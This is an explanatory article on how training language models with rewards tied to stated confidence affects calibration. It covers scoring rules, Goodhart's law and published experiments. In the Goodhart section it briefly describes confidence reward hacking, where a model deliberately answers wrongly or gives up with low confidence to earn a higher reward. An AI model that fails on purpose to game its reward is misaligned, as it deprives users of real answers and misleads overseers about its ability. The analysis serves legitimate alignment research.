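# Does calibration survive when confidence becomes a training target?

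## Calibration, confidence and the ways confidence enters training

A language model can give a probability that each of its answers is right. The model is calibrated if these probabilities match the observed share of correct answers. For example, if a calibrated model marks 1,000 answers "90%", about 900 of them are right. If a developer then trains the model further with a reward that depends on its stated confidence, the answers it marks "90%" may no longer be right about nine times in ten.

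A model's stated confidence matters because people and programs act on it. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, point out that software often routes answers by stated confidence, so a confidently wrong answer can pass the filter meant to catch it. They also describe models trained only to produce correct answers as systematically overconfident, which gives developers a good reason to include confidence in training. But doing so turns a measurement into a target, and measurements often become less reliable when they are used that way.

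### Ten answers, three reports

Users want two properties from confidence, calibration and discrimination. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its absolute level. A model can do perfectly on one and badly on the other.

The table shows six right answers and four wrong ones, with three sets of confidence numbers. The model's own report puts 0.9 on five answers and 0.6 on the other five. The constant report puts 0.6 on everything. The corrected report keeps the model's two groups but replaces 0.9 with 0.8 and 0.6 with 0.4.

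| Answer | Outcome | Model's own report | Constant report | Corrected report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 2 | right | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 3 | right | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 4 | right | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 5 | wrong | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 6 | right | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 7 | right | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 8 | wrong | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 9 | wrong | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 10 | wrong | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
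| **ECE** | | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| **Brier score** | | 0.225 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| **AUROC** | | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) starts by sorting the answers into groups by confidence. In each group it takes the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, then averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group:

ECE = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − mean confidence|

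In the model's own report, four of the five answers at 0.9 are right, a gap of 0.1. Two of the five answers at 0.6 are right, a gap of 0.2. Each group holds half the answers, so ECE is 0.15. Papers usually use ten groups of equal width. The result is noisy when there are only a few answers per group.

The Brier score, which involves no grouping, is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome. The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and a lower score is better. The model's four right answers at 0.9 contribute 0.01 each, and its wrong answer at 0.9 contributes 0.81. At 0.6, the two right answers contribute 0.16 each and the three wrong ones 0.36 each. The total is 2.25, which divided by ten answers gives a Brier score of 0.225.

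AUROC measures only discrimination. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) defines it as the probability that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. In the model's reported confidence, the right answer is higher in 12 pairs, tied in 10 and lower in 2, so the AUROC is 17/24, or 0.71.

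The constant report has an ECE of zero, because six in ten answers are right and it assigns 0.6 to every answer. Its AUROC is 0.5, because every pair is tied. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) gives a similar example. If seven in ten pictures show cats, a classifier that always answers "cat" with confidence 0.7 has no calibration error. Neither report helps anyone decide which answers to check. The Brier score depends on both calibration and discrimination. It ranks the model's own report (0.225) above the constant one (0.24), whereas ECE ranks the constant one higher. The Brier score is also a strictly proper scoring rule, which means its expected value is best only when the reported probability is the true one.

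Correcting the reported confidences doesn't change how the answers are ranked, so AUROC stays at 0.71 while ECE falls to zero. A model that has lost calibration but kept discrimination can therefore be repaired if the outcomes of some answers are known, by measuring how often answers reported at 0.9 are right and replacing 0.9 with that frequency. Relabelling can't add discrimination to a model that reports the same confidence for every answer.

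In practice, training can produce something close to the constant report. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on mathematics problems from the DeepScaleR collection with a reward for calibrated stated confidence. ECE fell during training, but AUROC did not rise. The model had shifted probability among the few confidence values it used most until its average confidence matched its accuracy, without learning to tell its correct answers from its mistakes.

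ECE can also improve when confidence has not changed. If a model always writes 0.9 and training lifts its accuracy from 0.6 to 0.8, ECE drops from 0.3 to 0.1. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) warn about this effect in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, so they also report a version of ECE that counts only the groups where confidence exceeds accuracy. Their warning applies to any before-and-after comparison in which accuracy also changed.

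### Where the number comes from

Researchers read confidence from a language model in several ways, and papers on "calibration" often mean different ones.

Verbalized confidence is a probability or a phrase of certainty that the model writes in its output, such as "90%" or "almost certain". Token-probability confidence is calculated from the probabilities the model assigns as it generates text. A model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every candidate for the next one. Researchers combine the probabilities of the tokens in the answer in different ways. Ma and colleagues multiply them, which tends to give long answers lower confidence scores, while Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, take a geometric mean to remove the effect of length. As Fan and colleagues put it, such figures reflect how likely the text is,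 not how likely the answer is to be correct. A correct answer with many equally good phrasings can have a low probability in any one of them.

Output consistency is how much a model's answers agree when it answers the same question many times. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, compute it by grouping 16 sampled answers by meaning, taking the entropy of the group shares (a measure of spread) and converting it to a number between 0 and 1. The score is 1 if all 16 answers agree, even if they are all wrong. It is 0.5 if they split evenly between two meanings and 0.25 if they split evenly among four.

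Stated confidence and token-probability confidence can differ widely for the same model and questions. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compared the two item by item and found that stated confidence was higher by 25 to 60 percentage points on average. Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model that got 16% of the items right, had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.50 with token probabilities and 0.78 with stated confidence.

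Training on one measure of confidence doesn't necessarily change the others, because a reward acts directly only on what is used to compute it. The stated number is a short piece of text that comes after the answer. Training can make "70" more likely than "95" in that position without changing the probability of the answer or the spread of answers across samples. All three come from the same weights, so they may well move together, but the reward doesn't require them to.

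*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compares two measures of confidence in Qwen2.5-7B after reinforcement learning for correctness alone on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages. On held-out questions of the same kind, the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, while the probability of its answer tokens had an AUROC of 0.72. Their ECEs were almost identical, at 0.37 and 0.36, so calibration error alone would not have revealed the difference. The results for stated confidence also match what a model would get by writing "100%" every time. The model answered 63% of the questions correctly, so constant 100% confidence would give an ECE and a Brier score both equal to the share of wrong answers, 0.37, and the paper reports 0.37 for both.

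A model's stated confidence can also fail to match the consistency of its outputs, even after training aimed at calibration. Yu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a reward for calibrated stated confidence, then sampled several responses per question. Responses that gave the same answer came with different confidence levels, and these levels did not track how strongly the samples agreed.

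Studies of models' internal activations point the same way, though they disagree somewhat about how serious the problem is. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, fitted linear predictors to the activations of Qwen2.5-7B, one for how often the model would answer a question correctly and one for the confidence it would state. The two predictors' directions were almost perpendicular (cosine similarity below 0.04). Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually close to perpendicular, so this is evidence that the signals are separate, not that they are opposed. They got more persuasive evidence by adding a vector to the activations of Mistral-7B while it rated its confidence on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark. This moved its mean stated confidence from 60% up to 98% or down to 26%, even though the prompt asked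 only for a rating and the model didn't solve any of the questions.

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, are more optimistic. They studied Gemma 3 27B, mostly on trivia questions, and traced its stated confidence to an evaluation that the model forms just after answering and retrieves when asked for a rating. This evaluation explained a good deal of the variation in stated confidence that token probabilities did not. Stated confidence may therefore carry real information about the answer, at least in a model whose stated confidence was already fairly well calibrated (ECE 0.12). Both studies imply that models do not simply copy their stated confidence from token probabilities.

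Another weakness of token-probability confidence is that it depends on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang held each answer fixed and changed only the prompt, across five open models and four question sets. The mean token score of the same answers rose from 0.15 after a bare question to 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced them, and AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.76. Training a model to reason at length before answering also changes the text before the answer. Damani and colleagues observe that their trained model usually settles on an answer during its reasoning, so it gives the answer's tokens probabilities close to 1 when it writes them out.

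### Samples, scores and updates

Reinforcement learning can train a model without examples of ideal responses. The training program samples responses from the model, scores each one with a number called the reward, and updates the model's weights to make higher-scoring responses more likely. The scoring procedure can be an automatic check when the task is mathematics or code. For open-ended writing, it is often a second model that predicts what people would prefer.

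Many of the experiments on confidence use one algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which scores each response against the others sampled for the same question. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on DeepSeek's reasoning model, describes groups of 16. If four of the 16 are right and only right answers earn a reward, those four become more likely and the other twelve less likely. If all 16 earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from the question. GRPO also rescales rewards within each group, which can affect calibration. In the standard version, as Fan and colleagues note, every token in a response gets the same credit, so if a correct response includes "I am 95% sure", those words become more likely along with the answer.

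### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed of monetary policy that a pattern in the data "will tend to collapse" once policymakers use it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) splits the idea into four mechanisms, each with a plausible counterpart in training on confidence.

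*Regressional Goodhart* can occur with any imperfect measure. If the measure is the true goal plus random noise, selecting the cases where it is highest also selects cases where the noise happened to be favorable. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a team that drafts basketball players on height alone and gets tall players who are somewhat worse than their height suggested. A developer who saves fifty versions of a model and keeps the one with the lowest measured ECE is also selecting partly for favorable noise.

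*Extremal Goodhart* occurs when optimization pushes a system into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. Before training, a model's confident answers may well be right more often than its hesitant ones. If training rewards confidence, nearly all the model's answers can end up at the top of the confidence scale, where nobody had observed that relationship.

*Causal Goodhart* covers interventions that change a measure without affecting the goal, such as a teacher changing the grades. Giving the overall accuracy as the confidence for every answer is one such intervention, and it brings ECE to zero.

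In *adversarial Goodhart*, a second party responds to the incentive. Manheim and Garrabrant cite the story, perhaps apocryphal, of a colonial bounty on dead cobras that led people to breed cobras. The equivalent here is confidence reward hacking, in which a model deliberately answers wrongly, or gives up, and reports low confidence because doing so scores higher than an honest attempt.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, where optimizing the measure further becomes useless, from a strong form, where it does harm. They prove that the form depends on the tails of the distribution of the discrepancy between measure and goal. If very large discrepancies are common enough, optimizing the measure will select for them.

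The standard demonstration in language models is OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied what happens when training pushes hard on a reward model, a model that predicts which of two responses a person would prefer. Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to stand in for the human labelers and called its score the gold score. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its judgments, then optimized a language model against a proxy and tracked both scores. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first, peaked and then fell.

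For reinforcement learning the gold score fitted a simple curve:

gold score = d × (α − β log d)

Here d measures how far the trained model's outputs have moved from the initial model's, calculated as the square root of the KL divergence (a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions), and α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. The curve peaks where its slope is zero, at log d = α/β − 1. In these experiments α barely depended on the size of the proxy and β shrank as the proxy grew, so a larger proxy moved the peak to a higher d but did not remove it.

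Gao and colleagues also used Manheim and Garrabrant's categories to ask which mechanism explained their results. Under simple assumptions about the noise, regressional Goodhart alone would make the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score but never fall. The gold score did fall, so something else had to be involved. They attributed most of the decline to extremal Goodhart, meaning that training had pushed the model's responses outside the range the proxy had learned from. They did not expect adversarial effects from models of that ability.

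The experiment did not study confidence, and its gold standard was another model. Its results apply to confidence only to the extent that there is a similar gap between what the reward measures and what the developer wants. That gap varies a great deal. A learned reward model is an approximation that can be wrong about any response. An automatic check of an arithmetic answer is almost always correct, and a proper scoring rule applied to that check leaves little to exploit on the training questions, at least while the answers stay fixed.

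### Four places for confidence in the reward

The size of the gap depends first on where confidence enters the reward. The table gives the simplest reward for each of the four main cases. Stated confidence q is between 0 and 1, and a checker returns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Case | Reward | Right, at 90% | Wrong, at 90% | Wrong, at 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence is unscored | outcome | 1 | 0 | 0 |
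| Confidence is itself the reward | q | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Confidence is scored against outcomes | −(q − outcome)² | −0.01 | −0.81 | 0 |
| Confidence is scored together with the answer | outcome − (q − outcome)² | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0 |

**Confidence is unscored** in reinforcement learning that rewards only correctness, which papers usually call RLVR ("reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards"). A lucky guess earns the same reward as a well-founded answer, and a wrong answer receives the same reward whether the model's stated confidence was 90% or 0%. Confidence can still drift, because the update changes the weights that produce it and reinforces whatever accompanied a right answer. Training on human approval doesn't explicitly score confidence either, but raters may prefer a confident tone, which would reward confidence unintentionally.

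**Confidence is itself the reward** when training rewards the model for assigning high probability to its own answer, or for agreement among its own samples. This is attractive because it needs no answer key, but right and wrong answers at 90% confidence receive the same reward, as the table shows. Any calibration that remains afterwards must come from a link between confidence and correctness that existed before training, which the reward does nothing to maintain.

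**Confidence is scored against outcomes** when a checker determines whether each answer is correct and the reward depends only on how well the stated confidence matched that result. Yu and colleagues' method, Rewarding Doubt, optimizes only stated confidence, using a logarithmic scoring rule. If the answers are already fixed, this is an ordinary forecasting problem. If training can change the answers too, the reward can favor wrong ones, because a wrong answer at 0% confidence scores higher than a right one at 90%, as the table shows. *CALIBER* (2026) therefore keeps a separate reward for accuracy, noting that a model can otherwise get a high calibration reward by being wrong with low confidence.

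**Some rewards score confidence together with the answer** by adding a term for each. Damani and colleagues introduced the best-known version, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). It gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, then subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence. Wang and colleagues used the same kind of reward on Qwen3-8B. A right answer at 90% confidence now scores 0.99 and a deliberate mistake at 0% scores 0, so the model no longer has an incentive to fail on purpose in this example.

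The four cases do not specify which kind of confidence the reward uses. Yu and colleagues' own method scores the answer together with its consistency with other samples. Right answers get a higher reward when they agree with the other samples, and wrong answers get a higher reward when they don't. Fan and colleagues reserve two special tokens, use their relative probability as the confidence, and fit it to outcomes directly rather than through a reward. A result for stated confidence under RLCR is therefore weak evidence about either method, even though all three train on both correctness and confidence.

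## What proper scoring rules guarantee and what they leave open

RLCR's squared error and Rewarding Doubt's logarithm are both strictly proper scoring rules. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the name to Winkler and Murphy in 1968 and the idea to at least 1952. Much of the theory comes from weather forecasting, where the forecaster has no influence on the outcome, but a language model in training does influence it, because the model also produces the answer that its confidence is about.

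### Why the Brier and log scores favor honest reports

Suppose an answer is right with probability p and the model reports q. The Brier penalty is (1 − q)² if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong, so the expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Both sides expand to q² − 2pq + p. On the right, p(1 − p) does not depend on the model's report q, and (q − p)² is zero when q = p and positive otherwise.

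The log penalty is −ln q for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. The expected penalty is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q), and its slope as q changes is

(q − p) ÷ (q(1 − q))

The slope is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it, so the minimum is again at q = p.

The two scores penalize the same error differently. Under the Brier score, a report that is off by 0.09 adds 0.0081 to the expected penalty, whatever the true probability. Under the log score, reporting 0.59 when the true probability is 0.5 adds 0.016, while reporting 0.99 when it is 0.9 adds 0.144, nearly nine times as much. The log penalty is infinite for a report of 1 on an answer that turns out to be wrong.

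Gneiting and Raftery also give a general test for whether a rule is proper, which is easiest to picture with rewards instead of penalties. Each report fixes one payoff for a right answer and another for a wrong answer, so its expected payoff plotted against p is a straight line. The rule is proper exactly when each report's line is tangent, at the reported value, to a convex curve showing what an honest reporter earns at each p. A convex curve never dips below its tangents, so a reporter who believes p can't expect to earn more by reporting anything else.

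If part of the expected-score curve is straight, several reports share one tangent, and the rule is proper but not strictly proper. Correctness-only RL is the extreme case because its reward ignores confidence, so the whole curve is a straight line and every confidence report is optimal. A proper rule therefore protects calibration only if it is strictly proper.

### Absolute error pushes reports to the extremes

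Absolute error, the plain distance between confidence and outcome, looks like a harmless variant of the Brier score. Its expected value is

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = p + (1 − 2p)q

This is a straight line in q, so the best report is 1 if p is above one half and 0 if it is below. The table compares the three expected penalties for an answer with a 70% chance of being right.

| Report | Brier | Log | Absolute error |
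|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |

An honest 0.7 has the lowest Brier and log penalties. Under absolute error it costs 0.42, and a false claim of certainty costs 0.30.

Brehmer and Gneiting (2018), in *Properization*, describe a general way to make improper scoring rules proper. Their method finds the report that the original rule favors for a given belief, then scores that report instead of the one the forecaster made. Applied to absolute error, this produces misclassification error, which depends only on whether the forecast was on the correct side of one half. Absolute error therefore gives a model an incentive to determine only whether its answer is more likely right than wrong, not how likely it is to be right.

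An honest forecaster who gives an event probability p has an expected absolute error of 2p(1 − p), exactly twice the expected Brier score, so the two measures rank honest forecasters identically. This makes the difference between them easy to miss when absolute error is used only for measurement. When a forecaster optimizes its score, the Brier score still favors reporting p, but absolute error favors reporting 0 or 1, whichever is nearer to p.

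*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) examines sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when the users are wrong. It suggests adding an absolute-error penalty to training, equal to the distance between the probability the model gives its chosen option and the outcome, but does not train a model with this penalty. Sahoo notes that the penalty is smallest when confidence matches the outcome. This is true of each answer once the outcome is known, but a model has to choose its confidence before then.

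In the paper, Qwen3-8B answered 55.6% of 1,000 multiple-choice MMLU questions correctly before fine-tuning. If we assume for simplicity that it had a 0.556 chance on each question, reporting 0.556 confidence every time would give an ECE of zero and an average penalty of 0.494. Reporting 1 every time would lower the penalty to 0.444 but raise ECE to 0.444. When the model is more likely to be wrong than right, the penalty pushes confidence down, as Sahoo intends. But the most probable of four options can't have a probability below 0.25, so a model trained hard on this penalty would end up with confidences near 0.25 and near 1 and few in between. Squaring the distance between confidence and correctness removes the incentive to report extreme confidences.

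Absolute error does less damage when the target is an average over several attempts instead of a single outcome. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that Ma and colleagues' reward, the absolute difference between confidence and a smoothed measure of accuracy, is not proper either. Expected absolute error is lowest when the reported confidence is the median of the target. For a single outcome the median is 0 or 1, but for the share of right answers in 16 independent attempts, each with a 70% chance of being right, it is 11/16, or about 0.69. Such a reward may therefore do little harm when the average covers many attempts.

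### The parts of a Brier score

A strictly proper score is best in expectation when a model reports the true probabilities, but most models don't, and their scores can improve without their calibration improving. This can happen because the Brier score also depends on something other than calibration. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, group forecasts by the number reported, as ECE does, and split the score into a calibration part and a refinement part. The calibration part is the average squared gap between reported confidence and accuracy in each group. The refinement part is the average variance of the outcomes within each group, which is a(1 − a) for a group with accuracy a.

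Refinement splits again, into the uncertainty of the outcomes as a whole and the amount by which grouping reduces it. If A is the overall accuracy:

Brier score = calibration part − discrimination part + A(1 − A)

The discrimination part is the average squared distance between each group's accuracy and A, and larger values are better. For the ten answers in the opening example, the model's own report gives 0.025 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.225. The constant report gives 0 − 0 + 0.24 = 0.24, and the corrected report gives 0 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.20.

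A forecaster's score can therefore improve while calibration gets worse, if discrimination improves enough. Foster and Hart consider weather that alternates between rain and no rain. A forecaster who gives 50% every day is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25. A forecaster who gives 75% on the rainy days and 25% on the dry ones is more useful to anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, and has a better Brier score of 0.0625. But this second forecaster is badly calibrated, because it always rains on the 75% days and never on the 25% days.

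The last term, A(1 − A), also matters for language models because training can change how often a model is right. Textbooks treat it as irreducible uncertainty because a weather forecaster can't change how often it rains. A model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 0.6 has an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.24. If training raises its accuracy to 80% and it now always reports 0.95, its Brier score improves to 0.1825 but its ECE worsens to 0.15, so reporting only the Brier score would hide the loss of calibration.

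Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, prove that the split into calibration and refinement holds for every proper scoring rule. They also prove that if the calibration part vanishes under the Brier score, it vanishes under every bounded proper rule. This result doesn't cover the log score, which is unbounded. Refinement is less stable, because which of two calibrated models discriminates better can depend on the scoring rule. Foster and Hart construct two perfectly calibrated forecasters, one of which does at least as well as the other under the Brier score but worse under the spherical score, another standard rule.

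Relabelling, which repaired the calibration part in the opening example, also works while outcomes are still arriving. In their earlier paper, Foster and Hart prove this for a procedure that replaces each forecast with the frequency of the event on the previous occasions when the forecaster gave that number. In the long run, this lowers the Brier score by at least the whole calibration part for any sequence of outcomes, as long as someone keeps supplying the outcomes.

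### Calibration error as a training target

Training on calibration error alone has two problems. The constant report already has an ECE of zero. Worse, on a finite sample, honest reports can have a higher ECE than uninformative ones.

*A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives an example in which each event has its own true probability, drawn uniformly between 1/3 and 2/3. An honest forecaster reports these probabilities. No two reports are the same, so each forms its own group with an "accuracy" of 0 or 1. Every report is at least 1/3 away from that accuracy, so ECE is at least 1/3. A forecaster who always reports 0.5 has an ECE of about 0.004 for 10,000 events, due only to sampling error in one large group. Even a constant report slightly above 0.5, which is miscalibrated, has a lower ECE than the honest forecast.

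Coarser groups shrink the gap but do not remove the incentive. Hartline and colleagues prove that, for the calibration measures known before theirs, replacing every report with the average of all reports never raises the measured error, whatever the outcomes. A developer who selects or trains models on such a measure therefore rewards uniform confidence.

Sahoo's paper also proposes constraining training so that a model's ECE cannot exceed the starting model's by more than a set tolerance. This would rule out gross overconfidence, but like the previous proposal, it would still allow a model to report the same confidence for every answer.

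#### Calibration without knowledge

A forecaster can be calibrated without knowing the overall accuracy in advance. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, considered a forecaster playing against an adversary that can choose any sequence of rainy and dry days. If the forecaster's method is predictable, the adversary can prevent calibration by making it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keeping it dry otherwise. But a forecaster who randomizes can, with near certainty, bring the calibration error as close to zero as desired without knowing anything about the weather.

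*Calibration* (2011), by the same two researchers, gives a short proof of a slightly weaker version. The proof fixes the number of days and allows only forecasts that are multiples of 1/k, such as 0, 0.1 and 0.2 when k is 10. It treats forecasting as a game in which the forecaster tries to minimize the calibration score and Nature tries to maximize it. If Nature had to reveal its strategy first, including the probabilities behind any random choices, the forecaster could work out the chance of rain each day, report it to the nearest multiple of 1/k, and finish with an expected score of at most about 1/k. The minimax theorem implies that the order of moves makes no difference when both sides may randomize, so the forecaster must have a randomized strategy that does as well without seeing Nature's plan.

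Other tests share the weakness of calibration tests. Foster and Vohra recount a theorem by Alvaro Sandroni about tests that give a verdict after a fixed number of periods and, with high probability, pass a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. For every such test, a forecaster who doesn't know them can use a randomized method that passes just as reliably, whatever the sequence of outcomes.

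The forecaster in these theorems sees each outcome before making the next forecast, which a deployed language model seldom does. But a model in training does get continual feedback, and its recent accuracy is enough to match its average confidence to how often it is right. Wang and colleagues' results for Qwen3-8B fit this pattern, since its ECE fell during training but its AUROC did not rise. So a low calibration error at the end of training is weak evidence that a model has learned anything about individual answers.

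#### Measures that do not punish honesty

Since 2024 several groups of theorists have looked for calibration measures on which a forecaster can't score better by misreporting. They call a measure truthful if the expected error is lowest when the forecaster reports the true probabilities.

Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024), in *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, found large failures of truthfulness in nearly every existing calibration measure when forecasts come one at a time. Their example repeats a block of three events, in which a fair coin flip is followed by a certain 0 and then a certain 1. An honest forecaster reports 0.5, 0 and 1. Over 100 blocks, the number of flips that give 1 will typically miss 50 by about four, which counts as calibration error. A strategic forecaster also reports 0.5 on the flip, but then reports 0.5 on the certain 0 if the coin gave 1, or on the certain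 1 if it gave 0. Exactly half of the events labeled 0.5 are then 1, so the measured error is zero even though the forecaster misreports one certain outcome in every block.

Haghtalab and colleagues address this by calculating the error on a random subset of the events. The forecaster doesn't know which past deviations will count, so it gains little by canceling them. Under this measure, an honest forecaster's expected error is within a constant factor of the lowest achievable.

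When all the forecasts come before any outcome, which is closer to how researchers test language models, Hartline and colleagues achieve exact truthfulness. Their measure splits the forecasts into two bins at a random threshold between 0 and 1. In each bin, it sums the differences between forecast and outcome and squares the total. It then adds the two squares, divides by the square of the number of forecasts, and averages the result over all thresholds.

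It works because the variances of independent outcomes add. If p is an event's true probability, the expected square for a bin is the squared sum of (report − p) plus the sum of p(1 − p), both taken over the events in the bin. Each event contributes its p(1 − p) once, whichever bin it lands in, so a forecaster can't reduce this noise by moving events between bins. The usual squared version of ECE divides by the size of each bin, so merging bins reduces the noise and the measure favors uniform reports.

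The new measure is still a poor substitute for the Brier score in training, because it is designed to detect miscalibration and barely rewards discrimination. In the example with probabilities between 1/3 and 2/3, the true probabilities have a variance of 0.0093. Honest reports beat a constant 0.5 by that amount under the Brier score, but by that amount divided by the number of events under Hartline and colleagues' measure. With 1,000 events, switching from the constant to honest reports gains about as much as correcting a bias of 0.003 in the constant.

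*Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) shows that when outcomes arrive one by one, no measure can be exactly truthful if it also goes to zero for calibrated forecasters and stays above zero for miscalibrated ones. Suppose ten fair coin flips are followed by ten certain 1s. Once in 1,024 runs, all ten flips give 0, and an honest forecaster who reported 0.5 each time looks badly miscalibrated. The forecaster could repair that record by continuing to report 0.5 through the certain 1s. This example rules out exact truthfulness for measures that ignore the order of events, and a longer argument covers the others.

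However, the gain from such opportunism can be tiny. Gokul and colleagues construct measures under which honesty is optimal up to a factor that approaches 1 almost exponentially fast as the number of events grows. They subtract an allowance for sampling error and add a small squared-error term, which is the Brier score. Proper scores can't fully replace a calibration measure, as Haghtalab and colleagues note, because even a perfect forecaster of fair coin flips always has a Brier score of 0.25. It makes sense to train on a proper score and test with a calibration measure.

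### When minimizing a proper loss gives calibration

The derivations above assume a reporter who can pick any number for any question. A trained model has limited capacity and an imperfect optimizer, so it will rarely reach the true probabilities. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows that, even short of those probabilities, it is enough for calibration if no simple adjustment of the model's outputs would lower the loss much further. An adjustment is a rule such as "whenever the model outputs 0.9, change it to 0.8". It depends only on the output, not the question, and it has to be smooth, meaning that the correction can't change by more than the output does.

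They call the largest reduction in squared error from such a rule the post-processing gap. They compare it with the smooth calibration error, a relative of ECE without hard bin edges, which is the largest average value of (outcome − prediction) × w(prediction) over smooth weightings w between −1 and 1. Their theorem bounds each by the other:

(smooth calibration error)² ≤ post-processing gap ≤ 2 × smooth calibration error

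The ten answers from the opening example satisfy it. Changing 0.9 to 0.8 and 0.6 to 0.4 lowers the Brier score from 0.225 to 0.20, so the gap is 0.025. The model is overconfident in both groups, so the best weighting is −1 everywhere and the smooth calibration error is 0.15. Its square, 0.0225, is just under the gap.

To prove the left-hand inequality, suppose the average error, weighted by some smooth function w, is β. Shifting every prediction by β × w(prediction) then lowers the loss by at least β², as expanding the square shows. A model with a smooth calibration error of 0.15 could therefore reduce its loss by at least 0.0225. The theorem does not cover discrimination, and the constant report also passes its test, since adjusting a single correct average cannot lower the loss.

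For the theorem to explain calibration in practice, three conditions have to hold.

The model family has to be able to express the adjustments. Logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum of its inputs through a fixed S-shaped curve, often can't. In Błasiok and colleagues' example, one class is spread evenly from −3 to 1 and the other from −1 to 3. The true probability of the second class is 0 below −1, one half between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S to these three steps, so it is miscalibrated even when it minimizes a proper loss perfectly. Always predicting 0.5 would be calibrated but have a higher loss. Deep networks can represent far more adjustments, for instance by using an extra layer to make one.

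The optimizer also has to find the corrections that would improve the score. Błasiok and colleagues argue informally that it should, because a correction that depends only on the output is a simple change for a large network, and developers of a leading model are unlikely to leave such easy gains unused. They prove a version of this for training that minimizes squared error plus a penalty of λ per unit of model complexity. If a correction adds at most one unit of complexity, the smooth calibration error is at most √λ, so even λ = 0.01 permits an error of 0.1.

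The guarantee requires the loss to be low on the whole population of questions, not just the training examples. Błasiok and colleagues use this to explain why an earlier generation of image classifiers was badly calibrated. Those networks fitted small datasets almost perfectly, so their training loss had little room to improve, although their loss on new images still did. Language models that see each document about once during pretraining come closer to meeting the requirement. Models trained with reinforcement learning on the same few thousand problems over and over may be more like the old classifiers.

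### Where the guarantee stops

A proper scoring rule guarantees only that the expected score is best when the reported confidence equals the probability of being right. Near that optimum, the incentive is weak. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, reporting 0.75 instead of 0.7 worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.0025. On a single answer, the same change improves the score by 0.0275 if the answer is right and worsens it by 0.0725 if the answer is wrong. Training has to detect the small average difference despite these much larger swings, and the proof that the rule is proper doesn't establish whether it will.

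The guarantee also applies only to the unmodified score. Gneiting and Raftery warn that forecasters often rescale a proper score against a reference forecast to obtain a "skill score", which is generally improper. Weighting outcomes unequally has a similar effect. If a developer doubles the squared error on wrong answers, the best report for an answer with probability p of being correct becomes p ÷ (p + 2(1 − p)), so the best report for a probability of 0.7 is about 0.54.

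Calibration achieved on the training mix of questions may not hold on another mix. Suppose half the training questions are mathematics, where a model is right 90% of the time, and half are law, where it is right 50% of the time, and it reports 0.7 on all of them. It is calibrated on that mix, and no adjustment based only on its reported confidence could improve its score. If 80% of its users' questions are about law and the rest are mathematics, its accuracy drops to 58% and its ECE rises from 0 to 0.12, even though the model is unchanged.

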